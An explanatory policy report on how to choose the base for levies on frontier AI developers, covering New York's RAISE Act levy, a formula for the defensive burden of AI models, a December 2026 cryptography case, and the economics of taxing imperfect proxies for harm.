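# Choosing the base for levies on frontier AI developers

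## What a levy base is and which AI levies exist

A levy is a compulsory payment by a defined group of firms, usually for a stated purpose. Its base is the measured quantity that determines how much each firm owes. For example, it could be an insurer's premiums or a polluter's tonnes of emissions. New York has passed a levy on frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law requires the largest of these firms to pay, from 1 January 2027, "pro rata shares" (proportional shares) of the cost of regulating them. The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), does not set a base for these shares.

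The sum at stake in New York is probably small, since it covers only the cost of administering one law. The same gap would matter far more in a levy to protect society from misuse of AI models and accidents with them. If a new model makes software flaws easy to find, hospitals and banks have to patch faster, which costs money. A legislature that wants AI developers to cover that cost has to choose the quantity that determines each developer's share.

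### New York's levy

Section 1428 is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York passed in 2025 and has since rewritten. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The payments cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act and do not fund anyone's defences. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, is responsible for administering the Act.

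The disclosure statement would be the natural place to collect figures for dividing the bill. It has to list names, addresses, contacts and major owners, but not revenue, computing power or users. The office can demand further information, so it could add these. A firm that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. A firm that fails to pay risks a charge equal to what it owes, but the wording is unclear on whether this is added to the debt or is just the debt itself. If it is just the debt, the main reason to pay on time would be the ban on operating.

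Going by press coverage, the department had apparently still not set the base by mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported on 18 November that the office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), had opened its registration portal on 10 November, and that large developers must pay assessments to fund oversight. The article gives no amount or formula. A rule or fee notice could still have appeared without press coverage in the State Register, New York's official gazette for rulemaking, so a firm expecting a bill could check there. DIGIT has the power to write such a rule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from an insurance-education publisher. However, the office made its first full-time hire only in September,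 according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

The department's older levies give some idea of what might come. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, divides the department's costs among the industries it already supervises. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect on New York risks. For banks and cryptocurrency firms, the legislature chose no base and told the superintendent, who heads the department, to use whatever proportions seem "just and reasonable", while section 1428 omits even that phrase.

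The department later wrote a rule for cryptocurrency firms. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that half of the supervisory part of each bill depends on the customer assets a firm holds, averaged over four quarter-ends, and half on the number of transactions it handled in the past year. On each measure, the department sorts firms into small, medium and large tiers, and every firm in a tier pays the same. This is probably the closest precedent for DIGIT. Because the money pays for supervisors, it makes sense to use assets and transactions, which roughly measure how much business there is to supervise but don't measure harm.

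### Payer, threshold, base, rate and incidence

The payer is the firm that the law makes liable. A threshold is the level of some measure at which a firm begins to owe, or moves to a higher rate. New York uses two thresholds, both in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

- A frontier model is a foundation model (a general model that users can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
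- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same two figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports that the two laws require as identical.

The revenue figure includes everything the corporate group earns, so a retailer with an AI laboratory could cross the threshold through grocery sales alone. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would stay below it, however capable its models. New York's follow-up bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the change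 as an attempt to include well-funded companies without public products. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's federal FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised, also took development spending into account. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" developer had to have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures were $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

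These thresholds all determine who is covered, but not how much each developer owes. New York's $500 million threshold does not indicate that the state will divide the bill by revenue. Only firms above the threshold owe a share, so a firm just below it owes nothing. Smaller developers still have to report critical safety incidents, so the large ones also pay for the office's work on those reports.

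The rate is the amount owed per unit of the base. In many taxes the legislature sets the rate and takes whatever comes in. New York's levy runs the other way round: the total comes first, and the department divides it. The name for this is apportionment, and the arithmetic is short:

a firm's payment = total cost × (the firm's base ÷ the sum of all firms' bases)

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and only two developers, Alder and Birch, are liable. (Both firms and all their figures are invented.) Alder has revenue of $45 billion and Birch $5 billion. If the base is revenue, the rate is 0.02%, so Alder pays $9 million and Birch $1 million. If the base is training compute and Alder used three times as much as Birch, they pay $7.5 million and $2.5 million. If the department counts firms, each pays $5 million. Under the same statute, Birch's bill can vary fivefold depending on the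 base.

Apportionment also shifts the loss from gaming onto the other developers. Suppose Alder rearranges its accounts and reports $25 billion instead of $45 billion. The office still needs its $10 million, so Birch's bill rises from $1 million to about $1.7 million. Under a fixed rate, the state would have lost the money. Rivals therefore have a reason to watch each other's figures, which is some help to a small regulator.

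A levy's incidence is who ultimately bears its cost, which may not be the firm that pays it. A developer can raise its prices, pay its staff less or leave its investors with lower returns. A levy that grows with every sale gives a firm a reason to raise its prices, while a flat yearly fee gives it much less reason to, so more of the cost stays with investors. This matters more than usual for a levy that funds defence, because the hospitals and banks it is meant to help also buy AI services. If developers pass the whole levy on to customers, these institutions pay part of it through their subscriptions.

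### What the levy is for

A levy on AI developers could serve at least four purposes. It could recover the cost of overseeing them, as in New York. It could discourage harm by charging firms for it. It could fund the defensive burden, which is the extra cost others bear to stay safe because a model exists or is in use. Or it could share the gains from AI with people who would otherwise miss out.

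Each purpose needs its own base. Suppose Alder runs one model on its own servers, behind filters. Birch runs a similar service, but last year it also released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That model is good at finding flaws in software. This year hospitals, banks and utilities spend an extra $100 million on defence. Misuse of Alder's service accounts for $20 million of this (400 cases at $50,000 each), and misuse of Birch's service accounts for $5 million (100 cases). They spend the other $75 million defending against the model Birch released.

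| Purpose | Base that fits | Alder pays | Birch pays | Birch's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover $10 million of oversight costs | Regulator's staff hours (6,000 and 4,000) | $6 million | $4 million | 40% |
| Correct incentives | Misuse the firm can still prevent, at $50,000 a case | $20 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Pay $100 million for defence | Extra defensive spending by others | $20 million | $80 million | 80% |
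| Share $1 billion of gains | Profit ($9 billion and $1 billion) | $900 million | $100 million | 10% |

The corrective levy and the defence levy are the two easiest to confuse, since both seem to make the polluter pay. They differ in how they apply to Birch's release. Birch cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so a new charge for last year's release changes nothing about that model. If the legislature had announced the charge before the release, it might have changed Birch's mind, and a well-designed corrective levy would do that for the next release. The defence levy exists to pay the hospitals' bill, so it still has to collect the $75 million from someone.

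Using one base for every purpose would work badly in this example. Revenue is split 90 to 10 between the two firms, the same as profit, so it would work well for sharing gains. But if the levy were meant to pay for defence, a revenue base would charge Birch $10 million for a burden of $80 million, and Alder would pay the rest.

The table also assumes that somebody can trace each dollar of a hospital's security spending to a particular model, which nobody can do with any precision. A real levy has to use a proxy, a quantity that the state can measure in place of the burden. The possible proxies are training compute, revenue, users, capability tiers (classes of models grouped by what tests show they can do) and risk-rated premiums (payments scaled to an advance assessment of how dangerous a firm's activity is).

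### Levies and proposals so far

Most current proposals to tax AI address job losses, and few address societal defence. This limits how much the designer of a defence levy can borrow from them, because a base that tracks displaced wages or company profits may not track the cost of stopping cyberattacks or engineered pathogens.

Related charges and proposals use quite different bases. The European Union charges very large online platforms for their supervision according to their user numbers. H.R. 10044, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would base its charge on AI sales. New York's governor has recommended that local governments ask developers of new data centres for at least $1 million per megawatt, according to Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*.

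Senator Bernie Sanders's bill S. 4825 would levy equity, meaning ownership of the AI companies themselves, which is not one of the five bases above. The value of a company's shares depends on what investors expect it to earn, so equity is a reasonable base if the purpose is to share the gains. It is a poor guide to the defensive burden, because a company can be very valuable from selling ordinary office software, and one that gives away a dangerous model can be worth very little.

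A government can also make developers pay for oversight without a levy. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no levy, but the Act would have required each very large developer to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. New York's financial regulator similarly charges each insurer it examines for the cost of that examination. Under both arrangements each firm pays for its own oversight, so nobody has to choose a base. This works because oversight work concerns an identifiable firm. It doesn't work for defence, because a hospital hardens its network against every capable model at once and has no single developer to invoice.

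### Three tests for a base

Bases for a defence levy should be compared on whether they track the burden, are hard to game and spare low-risk firms.

A base tracks the burden if payments rise and fall with the costs that a developer's models impose on others. If one firm's models cost defenders twice as much as another's, the first firm should owe about twice as much. No proxy will match these costs exactly, so a proxy should be judged by how large its errors are and whether they are all in the same direction.

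A base resists gaming if the cheapest way for a firm to lower its bill is to reduce the burden. Moving revenue to an affiliate, or stopping a training run just short of a threshold, lowers the bill without protecting anyone. New York's definition already blocks two such moves by counting affiliates' revenue and the computing power used for later modifications.

Sparing low-risk firms is a separate test from the first, because a base can track the burden well on average and still overcharge a few harmless developers. A firm that trains a very large model for weather forecasting could face a heavy bill under a compute base while adding almost nothing to anyone's defence costs. The bill would matter to that firm and to anyone thinking of starting a similar one, even if it barely changed the industry average.

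The tests can conflict. Equal shares, such as the $5 million each for Alder and Birch, are almost impossible to game because a firm can't easily pass itself off as less than one firm. But they ignore the burden completely, so a harmless developer pays as much as a reckless one. At the other extreme, a panel of experts who judged each model's dangers could in principle follow the burden closely, but every developer would have a strong reason to dispute the panel's judgments.

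## Working out the defensive burden the levy should follow

To judge whether a base tracks the defensive burden, a legislature first has to list the costs that make it up. Some of these costs depend little on how many people use a model. Once any model can find a new kind of software flaw, hospitals have to patch their systems whether the model has ten users or ten million. But banks face more fraud as more fraudsters use a model.

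Electricity grids have a similar mixture of costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how utilities have to build for the demand they expect from data centres, even if it never arrives. A tax on electricity used would miss that cost. Ohio instead makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

### A formula for the burden

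The burden has three parts:

- **Capability costs** arise once, when any model first reaches a dangerous ability. They include patching software, replacing cryptography and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a pathogen.
- **Use costs** grow with the amount people use a model. They include banks' fraud checks and care for users whom a chatbot has harmed.
- **Copy costs** arise when a developer loses control of a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it. The developer may have published them, or a thief may have stolen them. Either way, it can no longer ban an abusive user or withdraw the model.

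Added together, they give:

B = Σ F_k + Σ (h_i × U_i) + Σ (p_i × D_i)

The sign Σ means "add up over all cases", and the other symbols are:

- B is the expected defensive burden for one year, in dollars.
- F_k is what others spend that year because some model has reached dangerous ability k. The sum runs over abilities, so a second model with the same ability adds nothing.
- U_i is the amount of use of model i through its developer's service, and h_i is the average cost to others per unit of use, after the developer's safeguards have had their effect.
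- p_i is the probability that the weights of model i are outside the developer's control. It is 1 for an open-weight model and should be low for a well-guarded one. D_i is the cost to others that year if the weights are out.

For Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, the $100 million burden was $25 million in use costs and $75 million in copy costs. Suppose the next year is the same, except Alder trains the first model that could help a novice make a pathogen. DNA suppliers spend $40 million on screening. Alder keeps the weights to itself, but there is a 2% chance that someone steals them, which would cost others $100 million. The burden is now $40 million + $25 million + ($75 million + $2 million) = $142 million. If use of both firms' services doubled, the burden would rise by $25 million. If both firms shut their services down, $117 million would remain.

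The three terms also affect each other. When a developer publishes a dangerous model, defenders have less time, and rushed patching costs more. Once they have patched, a stolen model can do less damage. D_i should therefore include only the cost that remains after the spending in F_k, so that the levy doesn't charge for the same protection twice.

It is also hard to decide which spending is extra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on monitoring for AI-driven attacks and $3 million on replacing servers that were due for replacement in 2020. The $1 million clearly belongs in the burden. If the levy also paid the $3 million, it would reward hospitals for putting off upgrades. But without AI the hospital might have run its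 old servers safely for another five years, so leaving out the whole $3 million seems wrong too.

### The cryptography case of December 2026

Almost all the costs in one recent case are capability costs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The firms said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods.

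According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies had already said jointly on 2 December that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its release, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat". The two positions are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

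In Britain, the NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing timelines. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said "there is no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and the target for moving the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

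Little else is public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the US government has not said which algorithms are affected, and warns against confusing these findings with the research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The distinction matters for the defensive burden because some of the new standards rely on lattice cryptography. If those standards had failed, defenders would have had to replace them as well as the older algorithms they supersede.

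An unreleased model has no outside use, so its use costs in the formula are zero. Its copy costs are probably small but not zero, since someone could steal the weights. Both firms say they have tightened security around their most capable models. Nearly all of the burden therefore comes from F_k, the cost of moving to new cryptography sooner.

### How much defence costs

OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), from the White House budget office, estimates that moving the civilian systems that federal agencies have prioritized to post-quantum cryptography will cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars from 2025 to 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems, state governments and private firms. OMB calls the agencies' figures a "rough order of magnitude".

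Later evidence gives little reason to treat the figure as firmer than that. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out three practices needed to prepare for the move, partly because agencies lacked processes for listing their vulnerable cryptography and working out the funding they needed. The audit is the public version of a restricted report from September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since.

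Even if OMB's $7.1 billion estimate were precise, AI developers should be charged only for the extra cost of doing the work sooner. OMB made the estimate because of quantum computers, more than two years before the AI findings became public, so agencies would have to spend most of the money even if no AI model existed. Suppose they spent the whole sum three years earlier than planned. At 4% interest, the earlier spending would cost about $0.9 billion, and a 10% premium for rushed work would add $0.7 billion. The extra cost would be about $1.6 billion, less than a quarter of OMB's estimate. The three years, the interest rate and the premium are all assumptions, and other reasonable choices could easily halve or double the result.

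Civilian agencies may not bring their migrations forward by three years, or at all. An executive order in June had already required them to convert their most important systems by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish by 2035. The NSA addressed its call to accelerate to owners of national security systems, which the $7.1 billion excludes. Britain's official timetable has not changed, so the extra cost there may be small, though it would be more than zero if organisations that had treated the deadlines as optional now meet them. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027, but they bear that cost themselves, so it isn't part of the burden on others.

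This estimate covers one government's share of one capability cost. For DNA screening, fraud and released weights, a legislature would probably have to commission its own figures. For each, it could ask what defenders would have spent anyway, what they spend now, and how much of the difference they would avoid if the models did not exist. Until the legislature has answers, it would be safer to base the levy's total on a list of approved defence projects than on an estimate of the whole burden.

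### What each base would have charged

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell other models, so a levy on revenue would have brought in money from them anyway. A hypothetical laboratory that sells nothing isolates the effect of the finding. It has trained one model, which finds the same weaknesses, and has never released it.

| Base | What the laboratory owes for the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The full charge for a training run of that size | The computation has already taken place |
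| Revenue | Nothing | The model has no sales |
| Users | Nothing | The model has no users outside the laboratory |
| Capability tier | A high charge, if the law covers unreleased models and the tests include cryptography | The model has reached a dangerous ability |
| Risk-rated premium | Anything from a little to a lot | The amount depends on whether the assessor expected such a finding |

Revenue and user numbers fail completely as measures of the defensive burden in this case, as they would for any capability that a developer discovers before release. Under New York's revenue threshold, this laboratory would not be liable.

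A levy on training compute produces a charge, but the finding doesn't affect the amount. Capability tiers come closest to following the cost of defense, but they depend on someone having run the right test, and a developer that expects a bad result to raise its levy has a reason not to run it.

That is a serious problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses through their own testing. They say they test for cryptographic ability partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If a levy had charged them for reporting what they found, they might have tested less or kept quiet, and defenders would have lost that time. One remedy is to base the levy on each large model's cryptographic ability, measured by tests the regulator runs, so that a firm cannot lower its bill by testing less.

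### Charging the first developer or all of them

A second model with the same ability adds nothing to the defensive cost F_k, so whoever designs the levy has to decide which developers pay that cost. On the marginal view, the first developer to reach the ability pays, because its model triggered the spending. On the average view, all developers that reach it share the cost.

Suppose hospitals spend $90 million on patching after Alder's model gains the ability to find a new kind of flaw. Birch's model gains the same ability six months later, and a third developer's model follows within the year. If the first developer pays, Alder owes the full $90 million. If all three share equally, each owes $30 million.

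The marginal view overstates what Alder did, although neither of the later models caused any hospital to spend more, and a developer that knows it will pay the whole bill has a reason to think before crossing the line. Without Alder, hospitals would have spent the same $90 million six months later because of Birch. Alder added only the cost of spending it half a year early, which at 4% a year is about $1.8 million, plus whatever the haste costs. A strict marginal charge would collect that and leave about $88 million of the hospitals' bill unpaid.

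When two firms make discoveries simultaneously, a strict marginal charge can be zero for both. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had found nothing in 2026, the other would still have reported weaknesses. If both sets of findings require the same defensive work, which outsiders can't check, neither firm's model added to that work by itself. Neither firm would then owe anything, although the work still has to be done. Outsiders also couldn't apply the simpler rule that the first firm to discover the weaknesses pays, because the firms are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

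Anthropic and OpenAI also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, the firms may have saved defenders money by finding the weaknesses before someone hostile did. The firms have an obvious interest in this argument. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which makes it more likely that others would soon have done so too.

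For a levy meant to pay for defence, the average view is the better starting point because it raises the whole sum and doesn't require anyone to establish who was first. But under this view, a developer that reaches the ability five years later, after every hospital has patched its systems, would pay for work that its model had no part in causing. A rule for sharing the cost within a capability tier would have to deal with such latecomers. The marginal view makes more sense for a corrective levy, which doesn't have to raise a particular total.

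### The AI superfund and its climate model

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposed a version of the average view, modeled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act. That law makes the largest fossil fuel companies pay a proportional share of what climate change costs the state. Under Frazier's proposal, AI developers would pay part of the public cost of recovering from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Large companies that adopt AI quickly would also pay for some of the unemployment they cause, but that cost is not part of the defensive burden.

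The proposal works only if the state can determine each firm's burden fairly and accurately, which Frazier concedes is "a big if". Frazier suggests that this may be easier than people think, because a handful of firms make the most advanced models and some of their products have more than 100 million monthly users. But a short list of firms only shows whom to bill, not how much. If user numbers set the shares, firms would owe nothing for the unreleased models of December 2026.

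Costs are easier to divide under climate laws because a ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so a state can charge each company for its share of the total. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) explains that New York's law covered companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. It would have divided $75 billion among them by their share of emissions, payable over 25 years. AI misuse has no comparable unit of measurement. A usage meter does not distinguish an hour spent drafting emails with a model from an hour spent using it to look for flaws in a hospital's network.

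Even with a good base, New York's law failed in court. On 31 August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, overrides it. The judge found its way of recovering costs "nearly identical" to damages claims that an appeals court had rejected in 2021. As of September, New York had not said whether it would appeal. Campaigner Cassidy DiPaola, quoted in News From The States, points out that the ruling does not bind other states. Vermont is in a weaker position than most, because the 2021 appeals decision is binding there too. NRDC, an environmental group helping to defend both laws, reports in *Climate Superfund Laws Defense Cases* that the court heard oral argument in the challenge to Vermont's law in March 2026. That case was still pending in September. The US Supreme Court had scheduled argument for 5 October in a Colorado case that raises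 similar issues, Suncor Energy v. Boulder County.

The main ground of the New York ruling probably wouldn't defeat a state AI levy, because Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI. The judge also held that the federal government's control of foreign affairs would bar any demand on a foreign producer, which is more worrying. If courts applied that to AI, a state might be unable to charge a foreign developer whose open-weight model anyone in the state can download. Domestic firms would then have to cover that developer's copy costs, or the state would go without the money.

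The judge did not rule on the challengers' other constitutional arguments. Frazier had expected disputes over whether such laws punish companies for conduct that was legal at the time. A state could reduce that risk by charging only for models trained or released after the levy becomes law, but it would then collect nothing for weights already in circulation, such as those of Birch's open-weight model.

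## What a tax on an imperfect proxy can achieve

Economists have studied how well taxes on a proxy work, mostly using cars, because fuel is easy to tax but measuring every car's emissions is impractical. Their results show how to set a single rate for payers who do different amounts of harm, and how much less a tax on a proxy achieves than a tax on the harm itself.

### A tax equal to the marginal harm

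A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm that each extra unit of an activity does to others. Economists usually trace the idea to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?* (Medema 2020) challenges the common view that the tradition has been unbroken since then.

Suppose, as before, that misuse of Alder's service costs others $50,000 a case and there are 400 cases a year. The state charges Alder $50,000 for each one. With better filters Alder could prevent the first 100 cases for $10,000 each and the next 100 for $40,000 each, but the rest would cost $90,000 each. So it prevents 200 cases and pays the levy on the other 200. This is also the best outcome for society, because preventing the remaining cases would cost more than the harm they do. To set the levy, the state needs to know the harm per case but nothing about Alder's filters.

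The tax should equal the marginal harm (the harm from one more unit), which can be far below the average. In the earlier example with a burden of $142 million, a 1% rise in use would add $250,000, not $1.42 million, because most of the burden came from decisions to train a model, guard its weights or publish them. A corrective levy has to affect those decisions too. Collecting the whole $142 million through a charge on use would discourage a lot of harmless use and leave most of the burden in place.

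### One rate for unequal harms

A legislature that can't measure each developer's harm may have to charge them all the same rate. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single price for a similar problem, a congested facility such as a road whose users cause different amounts of harm. The best surcharge is an average of the marginal harms, weighted by how strongly each payer responds to the price:

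t = Σ (s_i × m_i) ÷ Σ s_i

Here t is the best single rate, m_i is the harm payer i does per unit, and s_i is how much payer i cuts its activity when the rate rises by one cent.

Suppose one AI developer causes 1 cent of harm per dollar of sales and another causes 9 cents. If each loses $100 million of sales for every cent of levy, the best rate is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5 cents. If the low-harm developer loses $300 million per cent instead, the best rate is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9) ÷ 4 = 3 cents. These losses affect the best rate because a levy reduces harm only when it changes what somebody does. In the second case, the low-harm developer would have made most of the sales that the levy prevents, and most of those were worth making.

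A single rate of 5 cents is wrong for both firms. The high-harm developer pays 4 cents too little, so it makes $400 million of sales that a 9-cent rate would have prevented. On average, the harm from those sales exceeds their benefit by 2 cents per dollar, a loss of $8 million. The low-harm developer pays 4 cents too much and loses $400 million of worthwhile sales, which adds another $8 million loss. The table compares these losses with those under no levy, ignoring customers who switch firms.

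| Low-harm firm's response | Best single rate | Loss with no levy | Loss at the best single rate | Share of the ideal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other firm's | 5 cents | $41 million | $16 million | 61% |
| Three times as strong | 3 cents | $42 million | $24 million | 43% |

A single rate can be perfectly efficient in an extreme case. *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013) describes one in which owners of clean cars drive the same distance whatever fuel costs, while owners of dirty cars drive less when it rises. The best tax then equals the harm from the dirty car, since it doesn't distort anyone else's driving. For AI developers, this would mean charging the low-harm firm 9 cents for 1 cent of harm. The formula measures efficiency, so it doesn't count that overcharge, but anyone designing a levy to spare low-risk firms has to.

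Diamond's rule also assumes that demand depends only on price. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of notes for an MIT course, gives a two-driver example from Diamond in which the best toll is zero, although each driver harms the other. One driver cares about the toll and the other about congestion. A toll pushes the first driver off the road, the second fills the space, and the first is worse off. Something similar could happen with AI if a levy led a careful developer to raise its prices and its customers moved to a careless developer that didn't pay the levy, perhaps one abroad.

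### How fuel taxes performed

Knittel and Sandler applied Diamond's formula to cars in California between 1998 and 2008, using records from the state's emissions inspections. They treated a gasoline tax as a proxy for a tax on nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. When the price of fuel rose 10%, the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides travelled about 2.9% less, the next two quarters travelled 1.6% and 0.6% less, and the cleanest quarter travelled slightly more. Because the dirtier cars responded more, the best tax was about 50% higher than one based on average pollution.

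Even at that rate, the tax removed only about 30% of the loss from pollution over the whole period, and about 25% in the later years. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), also reports a share of less than a third.

The tax did badly because a few cars were much dirtier than the rest. If all payers respond equally, the share of the ideal benefit that the best single rate captures is

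1 ÷ (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of harm per unit divided by its mean. In the first example above, v is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which gives 61%. In California v was roughly between one and three, depending on the pollutant, and the formula then gives between 50% and 10%. If one AI developer in ten caused all the harm, v would be three, so a flat rate would capture only 10% of what an ideal levy could achieve. Nobody knows how unequal AI harms are, but they could easily be that unequal if most of the burden came from one or two released models.

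Fullerton and West's earlier study, *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (2010), was more favourable. They matched 1,261 cars from a spending survey to emissions data and estimated that a gasoline tax alone could achieve 62% of the ideal gain, or 71% with added taxes on engine size and vehicle age. Knittel and Sandler's figure deserves more weight because they used inspection results and odometer readings for most of the state's cars, whereas Fullerton and West had to approximate both emissions and distances.

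Both studies support varying a tax according to information about the payer, but some information helps more than others. In California, letting each county set its own fuel tax removed less than an additional 5 percentage points of the loss. Varying the tax by vehicle type, especially age, helped most. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a rate that varied with a feature of the model that predicts harm.

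### Taxing a related product

A government can also tax or subsidize a product related to the harmful one. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, show that this gives a partial remedy when a direct tax is impossible. Use of the harmful product falls if the government taxes a product that people use with it or subsidizes a harmless substitute.

The direct tax is impossible for Birch's open-weight model, because anyone can copy the model for free and there is no sale to tax. A state can instead tax the computing power that people often rent to run it. But most people who rent computing power do nothing harmful with it, so a high tax would fall mainly on them.

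Green and Sheshinski also found that taxing only the related product can be the best policy even when a direct tax is available. Suppose everyone who misuses a model needs a particular add-on, and nobody else buys it. A tax on the add-on would reach only the harmful users, while a uniform tax on the model would fall on all users. Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, and Green and Sheshinski list several in which the usual advice to tax the harmful product directly is right.

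### The share of the benefit a proxy captures

A levy can do better than a flat rate if its rate rises with a measure that predicts harm. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020, found a simple way to estimate how much better. The method is to plot each payer's harm against the proxy and find the straight line that fits best, meaning the one with the smallest total of squared errors. This is a regression, and the standard measure of its fit is R-squared:

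R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line ÷ squared errors around the average)

An R² of 1 means the proxy predicts harm perfectly, and an R² of 0 means the fitted line predicts harm no better than the average harm does. Jacobsen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the possible benefit that the best tax on the proxy captures.

Suppose a state taxes four developers' sales at a rate that depends on a score. The best-fitting line gives a rate of 2 cents per dollar for each point.

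| Score | Harm per dollar | Rate from the line | Squared error of the line | Squared error of a flat 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cents | 2 cents | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 cents | 6 cents | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 cents | 8 cents | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 20 | 40 |

R² is 1 − 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. If each cent of levy again reduces each firm's sales by $100 million, the loss is $20 million under the flat rate and $10 million under the scored rate, so the score achieves half of the possible improvement.

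R² measures the improvement over a flat tax set at the average harm. In this example, having no levy would lose $70 million. The flat rate recovers $50 million of that, and the score adds only $10 million more. A levy that uses a proxy with a low R² can therefore be well worth having, even though the proxy itself contributes little. R² also isn't directly comparable with Knittel and Sandler's 30%, which measures improvement over no tax.

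The result holds under three main conditions:

- The harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax.
- Each extra cent of tax reduces sales by the same amount, so demand is a straight line over the relevant range.
- The errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond and to which products they switch between.

The first part of the third condition would fail if, for example, the firms that the levy undercharges were also the most responsive. In that case, a regression that gives more weight to responsive payers yields the best tax. When there is no proxy and the tax is a flat rate, that weighted regression gives exactly Diamond's average.

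The first condition is the most doubtful for AI. A developer can add filters, vet its customers or watch for abuse, all of which lower the harm per dollar of sales. These are the responses a corrective levy should encourage most, but R² doesn't measure them. Two proxies with the same R² could have very different effects on safety if only one rewarded better safeguards.

Jacobsen and colleagues tried the method on two proxies for cars, with opposite results. The first was an old laboratory test of fuel economy that US regulators kept using after the government introduced a more accurate one. The two tests implied lifetime fuel costs that differed by $1,700 on average, but R² was above 0.97. As long as regulators corrected for the average error, the old test was almost as good as the new one.

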